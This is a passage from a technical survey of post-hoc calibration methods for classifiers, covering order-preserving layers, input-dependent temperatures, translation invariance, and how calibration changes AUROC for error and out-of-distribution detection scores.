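| 60% | 0.693 | 0.673 | 40% | 60% |
| 75% | 0.693 | 0.562 | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 10% | 90% |

The constraint worsens calibration as well as accuracy. With A ahead, the confidence is above 50% on a group where the prediction is right at most 40% of the time. The constrained layer can't calibrate this group on its own, however much data it has.

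On the ten predictions from the opening section, the best temperature gave an NLL of 0.927, and a free layer reached 0.832. The best possible order-preserving layer would reach 0.884. It could completely correct the group with confidence 0.9, but in the other group it could only approach equal probabilities, because the backbone ranks class 1 first and class 2 is the most common. A nonlinear order-preserving layer could thus remove 0.043 of the 0.095 gap between the best temperature and the free layer, and the other 0.052 would remain because the layer has to keep the ranking.

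The results for structured matrix scaling also favour layers without an order constraint, if their penalties are well chosen. In the tabular comparison, Berta and colleagues found that structured vector and matrix scaling ranked significantly better on log loss than no calibration, while temperature scaling did not. This is stronger evidence against using a single temperature than against preserving order, because the comparison included no flexible order-preserving layer.

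### A direct test of the price

Comparing matrix scaling with temperature scaling can't show what the constraint costs, because the two also differ greatly in their number of parameters. Kirscher and colleagues therefore compared layers of similar size. They worked on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, or every voxel of a 3D scan. Each layer had a separate matrix for each predicted class. One version was free, one kept the top class and one kept the whole ranking. Kirscher and colleagues fitted them to the averaged probabilities of five networks, using 50 calibration images or scans for each dataset. The Dice score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, and 100 is perfect:

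| Dataset | Classes | NLL, free | NLL, top class kept | NLL, ranking kept | Dice, free | Dice, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads in aerial photos | 2 | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Brain tumours in MRI scans | 5 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Street scenes | 20 | 0.335 | 0.314 | 0.326 | 69.3 | 78.1 |

The free layer had a better NLL only on the two-class road images. There the constraint has a larger relative effect, since it cuts the number of effective parameters from six to four. On the other two datasets, the constrained layers did better on both measures, so the constraint probably reduced overfitting. All of these differences were statistically significant.

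On street scenes, keeping only the top class gave a lower NLL than keeping the whole ranking, which scored 0.326, the same as a single temperature. Some of this difference may come from the design of the matrices. Those that keep only the top class can still treat each of the other classes differently, while those that keep the ranking receive the other classes sorted by score and can distinguish them only by rank.

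Kirscher and colleagues also checked which predictions changed under ordinary matrix scaling, this time on averaged logits. On street scenes, the scaling changed the labels of 3.8% of pixels. Of these changes, 50.4% turned a correct label into a wrong one and 29.5% did the reverse; the rest replaced one wrong label with another. On brain scans, only 0.1% of voxels changed, but 74.8% of those changes were harmful and 18.6% were helpful. The Dice score fell from 79.4 to 73.4 on street scenes and from 76.9 to 68.4 on brain scans. In their illustrated examples, the changes lie mostly along the edges of regions, where two classes have similar scores.

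These results may overstate the danger for ordinary image classification. Kirscher and colleagues trained the networks on a combination of NLL and a Dice loss but fitted the calibration layers to NLL alone, so a layer could lower NLL while making the predicted regions worse. An ordinary classifier is usually trained and calibrated with the same loss, so the main risk is overfitting.

### When the guarantee is worth the price

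The argument for the constraint is strongest when calibration data are scarce, because the backbone's correct predictions can look wrong in a small sample. Suppose class A is correct for 60% of a group, class B is correct for the rest, and the backbone ranks A first. With 11 calibration examples, B has the majority in about 25% of samples. An unconstrained layer that follows the sample majority would then switch to B, and accuracy on the group would fall from 60% to 40%. With 101 examples, the chance of a B majority falls to about 2%. Penalties reduce this risk by limiting the effect of weak evidence, and the constraint removes it by preserving the backbone's class order.

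The case for the constraint is also stronger when the backbone is accurate. If 97% of predictions are correct, changing predictions can fix at most 3% of them and could make any of the others wrong. Mattei and Loureiro therefore recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration for very accurate classifiers. A weak backbone, or one strongly biased towards some classes, makes more mistakes that changing predictions could fix.

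The guarantee is essential when someone has validated the prediction rule separately. If a hospital has tested a network's tumour outlines, a calibration layer that moves those outlines makes the test results out of date. Kirscher and colleagues treat preserving the predictions as mandatory in such cases. Where it is optional, they recommend comparing constrained and unconstrained layers on data not used to fit either.

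A system can also keep its validated predictions by taking the label from the backbone and only the probabilities from an unconstrained layer. In the 60/40 group, it would then predict A and give it a probability of 40%. This probability is accurate, and it warns the user that the label is probably wrong. But the method works only if no later software recomputes the label from the highest probability, because that would change the validated predictions.

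## Building flexible layers that keep the class order

A nonlinear layer can be more flexible than a single temperature and still keep the top class. It can rescale the gaps between sorted logits, average several sets of probabilities, compute a temperature from each input, or use a separate matrix for each predicted class.

### Rescaling the gaps between sorted logits

Rahimi and colleagues designed a layer that works in four steps:

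1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply each gap between neighbours by a positive factor, which a small neural network computes from the logits.
3. Add the new gaps back up, starting from the lowest class.
4. Return the classes to their original order.

The logits (1, 3, 0) sort to (3, 1, 0), with gaps of 2 and 1. Multiplying these gaps by 0.5 and 2 changes them to 1 and 2, so the sorted output is (3, 2, 0). In the original order, the output is (2, 3, 0).

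| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| After rescaling the gaps | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| With a temperature of 2.58 | 0.260 | 0.564 | 0.176 |

The top class stays first, and the second class's probability rises from 11% to 26%. A temperature of 2.58 produces the same rise but quadruples the third class's probability. No temperature can raise the second class's probability while lowering the third's, because a temperature multiplies every gap between logits by the same number.

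Rahimi and colleagues prove that this approach covers every continuous order-preserving function. Let y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ y_K be the sorted logits. A continuous function preserves the order if and only if the gaps wᵢ in its sorted output vary continuously with the logits and satisfy

- wᵢ = 0 where yᵢ = yᵢ₊₁
- wᵢ > 0 where yᵢ > yᵢ₊₁

The lowest output can be any number, since changing it shifts all the classes equally, which cancels in the softmax. Adding up such gaps from the bottom gives a sorted list with ties only where the input had them. The condition on ties is needed for continuity. When two logits cross, the sorting step swaps their positions, but both classes have the same output at that moment, so the output doesn't jump. Conversely, the output gaps of any continuous order-preserving function meet both conditions.

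In code, with m as the small network and phi as its parameters:

```
order  = argsort(z, descending)
y      = z[order]
factor = softplus(m(z, phi))               # K - 1 positive numbers
out[K] = 0
for i = K-1 down to 1:
    out[i] = out[i+1] + factor[i] * (y[i] - y[i+1])
return out in the original class order
```

The softplus function, ln(1 + exp(a)), makes every factor positive. If all the factors equal the same constant, the layer is temperature scaling. The layer keeps the class order for any value of phi, so even an untrained or badly fitted network can make the probabilities worse but can't change the accuracy.

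Sorting doesn't interfere with fitting, because the sorted order depends on the logits and not on phi. The layer may lack a derivative with respect to the logits where two of them tie, but this doesn't matter in post-hoc calibration because no gradients pass to the backbone.

This network can't represent quite every function the theorem allows. For example, squaring each gap preserves the order but requires a factor that falls to zero at a tie, and the network's factors are always positive. Rahimi and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because exact ties almost never occur.

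### Sharing one function across classes

In the general version, the network m receives the logits in class order, so it can learn one correction for inputs where class 3 scores above class 7 and another for the reverse. This flexibility takes more data to fit. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and a typical CIFAR-10 calibration set, with 5,000 images, can cover at most a small fraction of them.

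The *order-invariant* version gives m the sorted logits instead. It can still correct the second-ranked class differently from the third-ranked one, but the correction can't depend on which classes hold those ranks. If it turns (1, 3, 0) into (2, 3, 0), it must also turn (3, 0, 1) into (3, 0, 2).

The *diagonal* version is simpler still. It applies one increasing function h to each logit separately:

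g(z) = (h(z₁), …, h(z_K))

A function with h(0) = 0, h(1) = 2 and h(3) = 3 reproduces the example. Temperature scaling is the special case in which h is a straight line through the origin. Rahimi and colleagues keep h increasing by training a network whose output is always positive and using that output as the slope of h. They compute h(x) by numerically integrating the slope from 0 to x.

Every diagonal order-preserving layer is also order-invariant, so the three versions form a sequence from most to least flexible. They differ greatly in size. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, cross-validation chose an order-invariant layer with about 324,000 parameters and a diagonal layer with about 140.

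### Results on 14 image classifiers

Rahimi and colleagues tested the layers on 14 combinations of network and dataset, with 10 to 1,000 classes and calibration sets of 2,897 to 25,000 images. They minimised the NLL and chose the size of each layer by cross-validation. For comparison, they also fitted an ordinary dense network with no order constraint. The table divides each layer's error by that of the uncalibrated network and averages over the 14 cases:

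| Layer | Relative ECE | Relative NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Temperature | 0.42 | 0.766 |
| Matrix with Kull's penalties | 0.50 | 0.768 |
| Dirichlet with Kull's penalties | 0.49 | 0.772 |
| General order-preserving | 0.41 | 0.765 |
| Order-invariant | 0.33 | 0.751 |
| Diagonal | 0.27 | 0.749 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.66 | not reported |

The least flexible of the three new versions did best, and the most flexible was hardly better than temperature scaling. For the general version, cross-validation chose hidden layers of only two units in eight of the 14 cases, which suggests that the calibration sets were too small to fit much larger layers.

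One network accounts for much of the diagonal version's lead over temperature scaling. PNASNet-5, an ImageNet classifier, was underconfident before calibration, and the fitted temperature raised its ECE from 6.1% to 7.1%. Without this network, the relative ECE would be 0.36 for a temperature and 0.28 for the diagonal layer. The diagonal layer still had the lower ECE in 11 of the 14 cases, but results varied between networks:

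| Dataset and network | ECE before | Temperature | Diagonal | Order-invariant | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.75% | 1.13% | 0.67% | 0.61% | 1.70% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 18.48% | 2.38% | 5.07% | 1.19% | 3.46% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 21.16% | 0.90% | 0.75% | 0.98% | 9.90% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 7.14% | 3.19% | 1.88% | 1.72% | 2.76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 6.54% | 2.08% | 0.87% | 1.09% | 12.97% |
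| ImageNet, PNASNet-5 | 6.10% | 7.13% | 1.17% | 0.84% | 3.16% |

The NLL results show more clearly where the extra flexibility helps. On the seven networks with at least 196 classes, the diagonal layer always had a lower NLL than a temperature. On the seven with 10 or 100 classes, it beat the temperature only once, and the penalised matrix, which can change predictions, had the lowest NLL of any method on six. An order constraint therefore helped mainly when there were many classes and relatively few examples of each.

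Rahimi and colleagues also reduced the CIFAR, cars and birds calibration sets to as little as 10% of their original size. The order-preserving layers remained more stable than penalised matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration in both NLL and ECE.

### Why g-layers kept their accuracy

The unconstrained network lost 33.4 percentage points of accuracy on one ImageNet classifier and 28.1 on another. Yet g-layers, the dense layers described earlier, have no order constraint either, and Rahimi and colleagues found that they barely changed accuracy. Both experiments used the same published outputs for several networks, so the results are easy to compare:

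| Dataset and network | Accuracy before | Change, unconstrained network | Change, three g-layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 71.5% | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-32 | 73.8% | −6.1 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 70.0% | −12.9 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 76.2% | −33.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | −28.1 | 0.0 |

The most likely explanation is the starting weights. The g-layers started as the identity function, and they lost accuracy when they started from random weights instead, especially with many classes. A random start is particularly risky on ImageNet, which has only about 25 calibration images per class. The paper on order-preserving functions doesn't report how the unconstrained network started, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

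Width may also have contributed to the losses on ImageNet. The unconstrained networks for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 had one hidden layer of 150 units, far fewer than the 2,000 or more that an identity start requires. But width can't explain the losses on CIFAR-100, where the hidden layers had 500 units and an identity start requires only 200. A narrower layer doesn't always do more damage either, since PNASNet-5 lost only 4.8 points with 100 hidden units. Fitting the same dense network from both starting points, with the same penalties and stopping rule, would separate these causes.

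### Mixing tempered, original and uniform predictions

A simpler way to go beyond one temperature is to average probabilities. *Ensemble temperature scaling*, which Zhang, Kailkhura and Han proposed in 2020, needs only one backbone despite its name. It computes

p = λ₁ softmax(z/T) + λ₂ softmax(z) + λ₃/K

where the three weights are non-negative and sum to one. The first two terms rank the classes in the same order, and the third adds the same amount to every class, so the ranking survives unless λ₃ is 1. The layer has three effective parameters, the temperature and two free weights.

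The uniform term sets a minimum probability. With λ₃ = 0.02 and ten classes, every class gets at least 0.002, so the NLL on any one input is at most about 6.2. The Laplace smoothing described earlier works the same way, except that here the weight is fitted on the calibration set. The uniform term also limits the top class to 98.2%, which would be too low for a group of inputs on which the backbone is right 99.5% of the time.

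In their segmentation study, Kirscher and colleagues compared this mixture with a plain temperature, applying both to the averaged logits of five networks. On the road images and street scenes, the NLL was the same to three decimal places. On the brain scans, the mixture reduced it from 0.029 to 0.010. Healthy background fills most of each scan and is easy to classify, so the best temperature probably raised confidence, and the uniform term limited how much the remaining mistakes added to the NLL.

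However, the mixture did not improve calibration at every level of confidence. Kirscher and colleagues also averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy giving every bin equal weight, so that the many background voxels would not dominate the average. By this measure, the error on brain scans was 9.6% before calibration, 16.7% with a temperature and 18.7% with the mixture.

### Predicting a temperature for each input

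Another option is to let the temperature vary between inputs:

p = softmax(z/T(x)), with T(x) > 0

This keeps the order of the classes, however complicated the function T is. It multiplies all of an input's sorted gaps by the same factor, 1/T(x). With two classes there is only one gap, so this design is as flexible as the general one. It is less flexible with three or more classes. For example, it can't turn (1, 3, 0) into (2, 3, 0), because the two gaps would need different factors.

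A temperature that depends on the size of the logit gap can adjust confident and less confident predictions by different amounts. For example, the two groups among the earlier 20 binary cases needed temperatures of 2.36 and 1.82, and a gap-dependent temperature can provide both.

In *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) use a neural network to compute the temperature for each prediction. They argue that the main weakness of earlier accuracy-preserving methods was a lack of flexibility, and they report better results than existing methods across many networks, datasets and measures.

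In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) point out that when a network is overconfident on average, a single temperature lowers confidence on correct and incorrect predictions alike, although some inputs need more confidence. They instead predict a temperature for each input. In tests with two image architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, this also reduced the ECE over the whole test set.

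A single fitted temperature goes to zero if the calibration set contains no mistakes. A temperature function flexible enough to single out groups of inputs has the same problem even when the set contains many mistakes, because it will separate out groups that have none, and lowering their temperatures towards zero reduces the NLL. Penalties, a lower limit on T or a very simple function can prevent this.

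*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) takes the simple route, with two positive parameters:

T(x) = a(1 − q(x)) + b

Here q(x) is the input's confidence quantile, which is close to 1 for the most confident predictions and close to 0 for the least confident. The temperature therefore falls from a + b to b as confidence rises. If the two groups of binary cases have quantiles of 0.25 and 0.75, then a = 1.08 and b = 1.55 give the required temperatures, 2.36 and 1.82.

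Because *a* is positive, less confident inputs always get a higher temperature. If a backbone's most confident predictions need the most softening, the best this formula can do is set *a* close to zero, which gives all inputs nearly the same temperature. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) bases the correction on the margin instead of the quantile.

Some methods use more information than the logits. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) write each logit as the product of the length of the backbone's feature vector, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. The feature vector's length scales all of an input's logits equally, so changing it acts like changing that input's temperature. Two small networks adjust the lengths and angles. They first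 train together with the backbone, and calibration then updates only these two networks. The method therefore doesn't apply to a backbone already trained in the ordinary way.

Esaki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Preserving Calibration via Statistical Modeling on Probability Simplex*, do start from an ordinary frozen backbone. They want to distinguish inputs that are ambiguous in themselves from inputs unlike anything in the training data. A single probability vector can't express this difference, so they model a distribution over probability vectors, called the Concrete distribution. It has a positive weight αₖ for each class and a temperature λ(x). They prove that the predicted probability of class k is

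αₖ / (α₁ + … + α_K)

whatever the value of λ. If each αₖ is exp(zₖ), this is the softmax, so ordinary training has already fitted the weights, and adjusting λ can't change the predicted class.

For the same reason, ordinary class labels give no information about λ. Esaki and colleagues therefore create blended inputs with blended labels. For example, an image made of 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% horse gets the label (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). They fit λ to these examples and report better calibration than with earlier temperature methods. The backbone has to process the new images, so stored logits are not enough.

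Calibration is more complicated for language models because an answer usually consists of many tokens, or pieces of text. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration of the next token from calibration of the answer to a question. They note that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated in both senses, and that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning make calibration worse. In 2024, Xie and colleagues and Shen and colleagues adapted temperature scaling to correct this miscalibration using calibration data. Shen and colleagues fitted the temperature by variational Bayesian inference.

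For a language model, the guarantee preserves the order of the options for each token, but not necessarily the order of whole answers. Suppose a two-token answer starts with A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the three possible second tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After B, the two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The most probable answer starts with B, at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, compared with 0.24 for the best answer starting with A. At a temperature of 0.5, the answer starting with B falls to 0.26 and the one starting with A rises to 0.33, so their order reverses. A program that always picks the most probable next token would still produce the same text, but one that compares complete answers could choose differently.

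### Ignoring the constant in the logits

Like vector scaling, order-preserving layers can produce different probabilities when the same constant is added to every logit. Take a diagonal layer whose function h has a slope of 1 up to 3 and a slope of 0.5 above that. It leaves the logits (2, 1, 0) unchanged, so class 1 keeps its probability of 0.665. Adding 3 to each logit gives (5, 4, 3), which has the same probabilities before calibration, but the layer turns these logits into (4, 3.5, 3) and lowers the probability of class 1 to 0.506. A diagonal layer applied to raw logits avoids this only if h is a straight line, which makes it equivalent to temperature scaling.

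Kirscher and colleagues call a layer *translation-invariant* if adding the same constant to every logit never changes its output. Temperature scaling and the three-part mixture have this property. Matrix scaling has it only if all the rows of the matrix have the same sum, because the constant then adds the same amount to every class's score. A layer with input-dependent temperatures has it only if adding the constant doesn't change the temperature.

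Giving any layer log-probabilities instead of logits makes it translation-invariant. This subtracts the quantity

F(z) = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

from every logit, and F contains the constant. The quantile method meets the condition automatically, since confidence depends only on the probabilities. Some methods use F on purpose because it can help to identify unfamiliar inputs. An example is *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024), which adjusts each input according to its energy, another name for F up to its sign.

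The constant matters more in segmentation than in ordinary classification, because it can vary from pixel to pixel within one image. Kirscher and colleagues measured the standard deviation of F within each image. It averaged 1.1 on road images, 2.5 on street scenes and 8.8 on brain scans. They then compared ordinary matrix scaling with two translation-invariant versions, one with equal row sums and one that uses log-probabilities, which is Dirichlet calibration. The boundary error is a version of ECE that gives more weight to pixels near the true edges of regions:

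| Dataset | Measure | No calibration | Matrix | Equal row sums | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | NLL | 0.088 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| | Boundary error | 9.1% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Brain tumours | NLL | 0.523 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| | Boundary error | 4.6% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Street scenes | NLL | 0.434 | 0.404 | 0.328 | 0.324 |
| | Boundary error | 17.0% | 15.6% | 9.8% | 9.6% |

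On street scenes, both versions significantly improved NLL and boundary error. The differences on brain scans were not significant, even though F varied most there, so a large variation in F doesn't guarantee a large gain. On roads, using log-probabilities helped significantly, while requiring equal row sums made the boundary error slightly but significantly worse. With two classes, this requirement leaves only two of the three effective parameters.

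These results favour log-probabilities more than those of Kull and colleagues on image classification, where matrix scaling on raw logits usually had a slightly lower log loss. The difference may arise because the constant varies within each image.

A translation-invariant layer can still change the predicted classes. On street scenes, the two translation-invariant versions reduced the Dice score from 79.4 to 72.8 and 70.4, slightly more than ordinary matrix scaling did.

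### A separate matrix for each predicted class

The layers in the earlier test of the order constraint have a separate matrix and offsets for each predicted class. Kirscher and colleagues designed them to protect the predictions as well.

The version that keeps the top class works with *leads*. If class 1 is the prediction, its lead over class j is dⱼ = z₁ − zⱼ, which can't be negative. The layer computes new leads as

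d′ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼdⱼ + cᵢ, with every aᵢⱼ and cᵢ non-negative

A sum of non-negative terms is non-negative, so class 1 still ranks first. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the differences between them, so the layer is also translation-invariant.

For example, the logits (3, 2, 0) give class 1 a lead of d₂ = 1 over class 2 and d₃ = 3 over class 3. Suppose the new lead over class 2 is d₂ + 0.5d₃ = 2.5, and the new lead over class 3 is 0.2d₂ + 0.5d₃ = 1.7. Class 1 is still first, but class 3 now ranks above class 2. The order-preserving version prevents this by sorting all the classes and applying the same formula to the gaps between neighbours instead of the leads.

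Unlike the layer of Rahimi and colleagues, these layers can produce probabilities that jump where two classes tie. Suppose there are two classes, each with a matrix entry of 1 and an offset of 0.5. If the logit for class 1 is higher by 0.001, the layer increases that lead to 0.501, which gives class 1 a probability of 62%. If class 2 leads by 0.001 instead, class 1 gets 38%. A negligible change in the logits can therefore cause a large change in the probabilities, which is appropriate only if the backbone is underconfident near the boundary.

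Kirscher and colleagues also tested *local temperature scaling*, a method that Ding and colleagues introduced in 2021. A small convolutional network reads the predictions across an image and assigns a temperature to each pixel. The original method reads raw logits. Switching it to log-probabilities improved or maintained every measure, but only the reduction in ECE on road images, from 0.4% to 0.2%, was significant. The table uses this improved version. All the layers in it keep the Dice score unchanged, and all use the averaged logits of five networks:

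| Layer | Effective parameters with 20 classes | Roads: NLL, boundary error | Tumours: NLL, boundary error | Streets: NLL, boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.088, 9.1% | 0.523, 4.6% | 0.434, 17.0% |
| One temperature | 1 | 0.068, 6.1% | 0.029, 4.8% | 0.338, 7.9% |
| Three-part mixture | 3 | 0.068, 6.1% | 0.010, 4.8% | 0.338, 7.9% |
| Local temperatures | 3,507 | 0.066, 4.0% | 0.014, 9.0% | 0.342, 7.5% |
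| Class matrices, top class kept | 7,600 | 0.067, 4.7% | 0.007, 3.1% | 0.327, 9.1% |
| Class matrices, ranking kept | 7,600 | 0.067, 4.7% | 0.007, 3.0% | 0.339, 7.9% |

The best layer depended on the data, with local temperatures doing best on roads and the class matrices on brain tumours. On street scenes, a single temperature came close to layers with thousands of parameters. Kirscher and colleagues tested significance only between matched versions of a layer, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

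Local temperatures nearly doubled the boundary error on brain scans compared with no calibration. Kirscher and colleagues attribute this to the easy background voxels, which dominate the NLL, so the network can lower its loss without calibrating the few voxels around a tumour.

The class matrices become impractical with many classes, since their K²(K − 1) effective parameters grow with the cube of K. They would have 990,000 effective parameters with 100 classes and about a billion with 1,000. The diagonal layer's size doesn't depend on the number of classes, but Kirscher and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

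## When detection scores stay the same and when they change

Many systems use a network's outputs both to predict a class and to flag inputs that need attention. They compute one number per input, the *detection score*, and flag the input if the score is too low. A calibration layer can change how inputs rank on this score even if it never changes a prediction.

### Two tasks and their scores

*Error detection* separates wrong predictions from right ones. A clinic might accept a network's confident predictions and send the rest to a doctor. Researchers call this *selective classification*. *Coverage* is the share of predictions the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those accepted.

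*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* flags inputs unlike the training data, such as a photo of a mushroom given to a network trained on dog breeds. Any prediction for such an input is wrong, but the network also makes many errors on ordinary dog photos, so detecting OOD inputs is different from detecting errors.

These are the most common scores:

- **Maximum softmax probability (MSP):** the highest class probability.
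- **Entropy:** −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is low when one class has most of the probability.
- **Largest logit:** the top class's logit before the softmax.
- **Margin:** the largest logit minus the second largest.
- **Energy:** the quantity F(z) = ln Σ exp(zₖ) from the previous section, with the sign chosen so that a high value indicates a familiar input.
- **Feature distance:** how far the input's internal features lie from those of training examples.

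A score that works for one task can fail at the other. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. The table compares MSP with KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training examples, and GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance:

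| Score | Right vs wrong predictions | Right predictions vs OOD inputs | Wrong predictions vs OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

MSP is the best of the three for finding errors, but it often gives unfamiliar images values similar to those of familiar images that the network misclassifies. GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the network classifies the familiar ones correctly, but it is useless for finding errors.

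### The rule for AUROC

For error detection, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For OOD detection, it compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones in the same way.

AUROC stays the same whenever one strictly increasing function φ maps the old score s to the new score for every input. If s(a) > s(b), then φ(s(a)) > φ(s(b)), and ties remain ties. AUROC is an average over such comparisons, so it doesn't change. The curve of selective risk against coverage also stays the same, because it depends only on the order in which the system accepts predictions.

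Only a strictly increasing map is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two inputs, but it gives the same output to all inputs on the same step of its function, and the new ties can change AUROC.

The rule's condition is sufficient but not necessary. AUROC doesn't change if two right predictions swap places, because it compares only right predictions with wrong ones. Swaps that raise AUROC can also cancel out swaps that lower it.

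Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, treat scores as equivalent if they rank inputs in the same order. They prove that, for binary classifiers, a score reaches the highest possible error-detection AUROC if and only if it ranks inputs by their true probability of error. AUROC depends only on the ranking. A classifier with 75% accuracy that assigns 75% confidence to every input is top-label calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. One that assigns 51% to every wrong prediction and 52% to every right one has an AUROC of 1 despite poor calibration.

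### Two inputs that swap places

An order-preserving layer can change AUROC, because it can change the ranking of different inputs. Consider input A with logits (10, 8, −10) and input B with logits (3, 0, 0):

| | Input A | Input B | More confident input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP at T = 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 | B |
| MSP at T = 2 | 0.731 | 0.691 | A |

The network predicts class 1 for both inputs at both temperatures. If that prediction is correct for B and wrong for A, the AUROC for this pair falls from 1 to 0; in the opposite case, it rises from 0 to 1.

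The inputs swap because A has one close rival to the top class and B has two more distant ones. Write MSP as one divided by a sum over classes:

MSP = 1 / Σ exp(−(z_top − zₖ)/T)

The top class always contributes 1 to the sum, and the other classes together contribute almost exactly exp(−2/T) for A and exactly 2 exp(−3/T) for B. These contributions are equal when exp(1/T) = 2, or T ≈ 1.44, and both inputs then have an MSP of 0.8. As T rises past this value, the input with the higher MSP changes from B to A.

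The extremes of temperature show what the score measures. Near T = 0, the closest rival dominates the sum, so MSP ranks inputs by their margin (2 for A and 3 for B). At very high temperatures, exp(−x/T) is approximately 1 − x/T, which gives

MSP ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (z_top − average logit)/T]

The ranking then depends on the gap between the top logit and the average logit. This gap is 7.33 for A and 2 for B. Changing the temperature therefore changes how much the classes with logits far below the top one affect the ranking.

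Changing T can also change how inputs rank by entropy. At T = 0.5, the entropy is 0.090 for A and 0.035 for B, so the prediction for B looks more certain. At T = 2, the entropy is 0.583 for A and 0.832 for B, so the prediction for A looks more certain.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two inputs have MSPs of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1 but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so their order reverses. The paper concludes that temperature scaling can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, those whose scores are exactly equal at some temperature. But two inputs swap whenever the temperature at which their scores are equal lies between the old temperature and the new one, which can be true of many pairs.

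Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes. On one input, the top logit exceeds the second by d, and the rest are far lower. On another input, the top logit exceeds each of the other 999 by g. The two inputs have equal MSPs when g − d = T ln 999, or about 6.9T. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 therefore reverses their MSP ranking when g − d is between about 3.5 and 6.9.

These swaps are consistent with the earlier finding that temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged. Refinement error depends on all the information about the class in the whole vector. MSP keeps only one number from the vector, and the temperature affects which information that number contains.

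### Why two classes can't swap

With two classes there is only one rival, so MSP depends on a single gap g between the logits:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

At every temperature, the input with the larger gap has the higher MSP. Entropy falls as MSP rises, so temperature can't change the ranking by entropy either. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the related result that, with two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of the probabilities a model assigns to the labels of different inputs.

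The guarantee requires one temperature for all inputs and a score from a single softmax. It can fail in other binary systems:

- **Adding an offset.** Let the logit of class 1 exceed that of class 2 by 2 on one input and by −2.5 on another. Their confidences are 0.881 and 0.924. Adding an offset of 1 changes the gaps to 3 and −1.5 and the confidences to 0.953 and 0.818. Both predictions stay the same, but the inputs swap places.
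- **Averaging over pixels.** An image with pixel gaps of 0 and 6 has an average confidence of 0.749, and one with gaps of 2 and 2 has 0.881. At T = 4 the averages are 0.659 and 0.622, in the opposite order.
- **Fitting several temperatures.** If each cross-validation fold has its own temperature, pooling the predictions before computing AUROC can reorder inputs from different folds.

### What each layer preserves

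The table assumes that the system computes the score from the calibrated output. "Same" means that AUROC can't change as long as the same predictions count as right and wrong:

| Score | One temperature | Shared increasing function | General order-preserving layer | Input-dependent temperature | Vector or matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Same with two classes only | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
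| Entropy | Same with two classes only | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Margin | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Largest logit | Same | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Energy | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Feature distance | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Any score from the original logits | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

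Each "same" has a short proof:

- **MSP and entropy, one temperature, two classes:** both depend only on g/T, as shown above.
- **Margin, one temperature:** the new margin is the old one divided by T.
- **Largest logit, one temperature:** the new value is the old one divided by T.
- **Largest logit, shared increasing function:** if the layer applies a strictly increasing function h to every logit, the largest output is h(largest logit).
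- **Feature distance and original logits:** the backbone is frozen and the score doesn't use the layer's output, so the number itself is the same.

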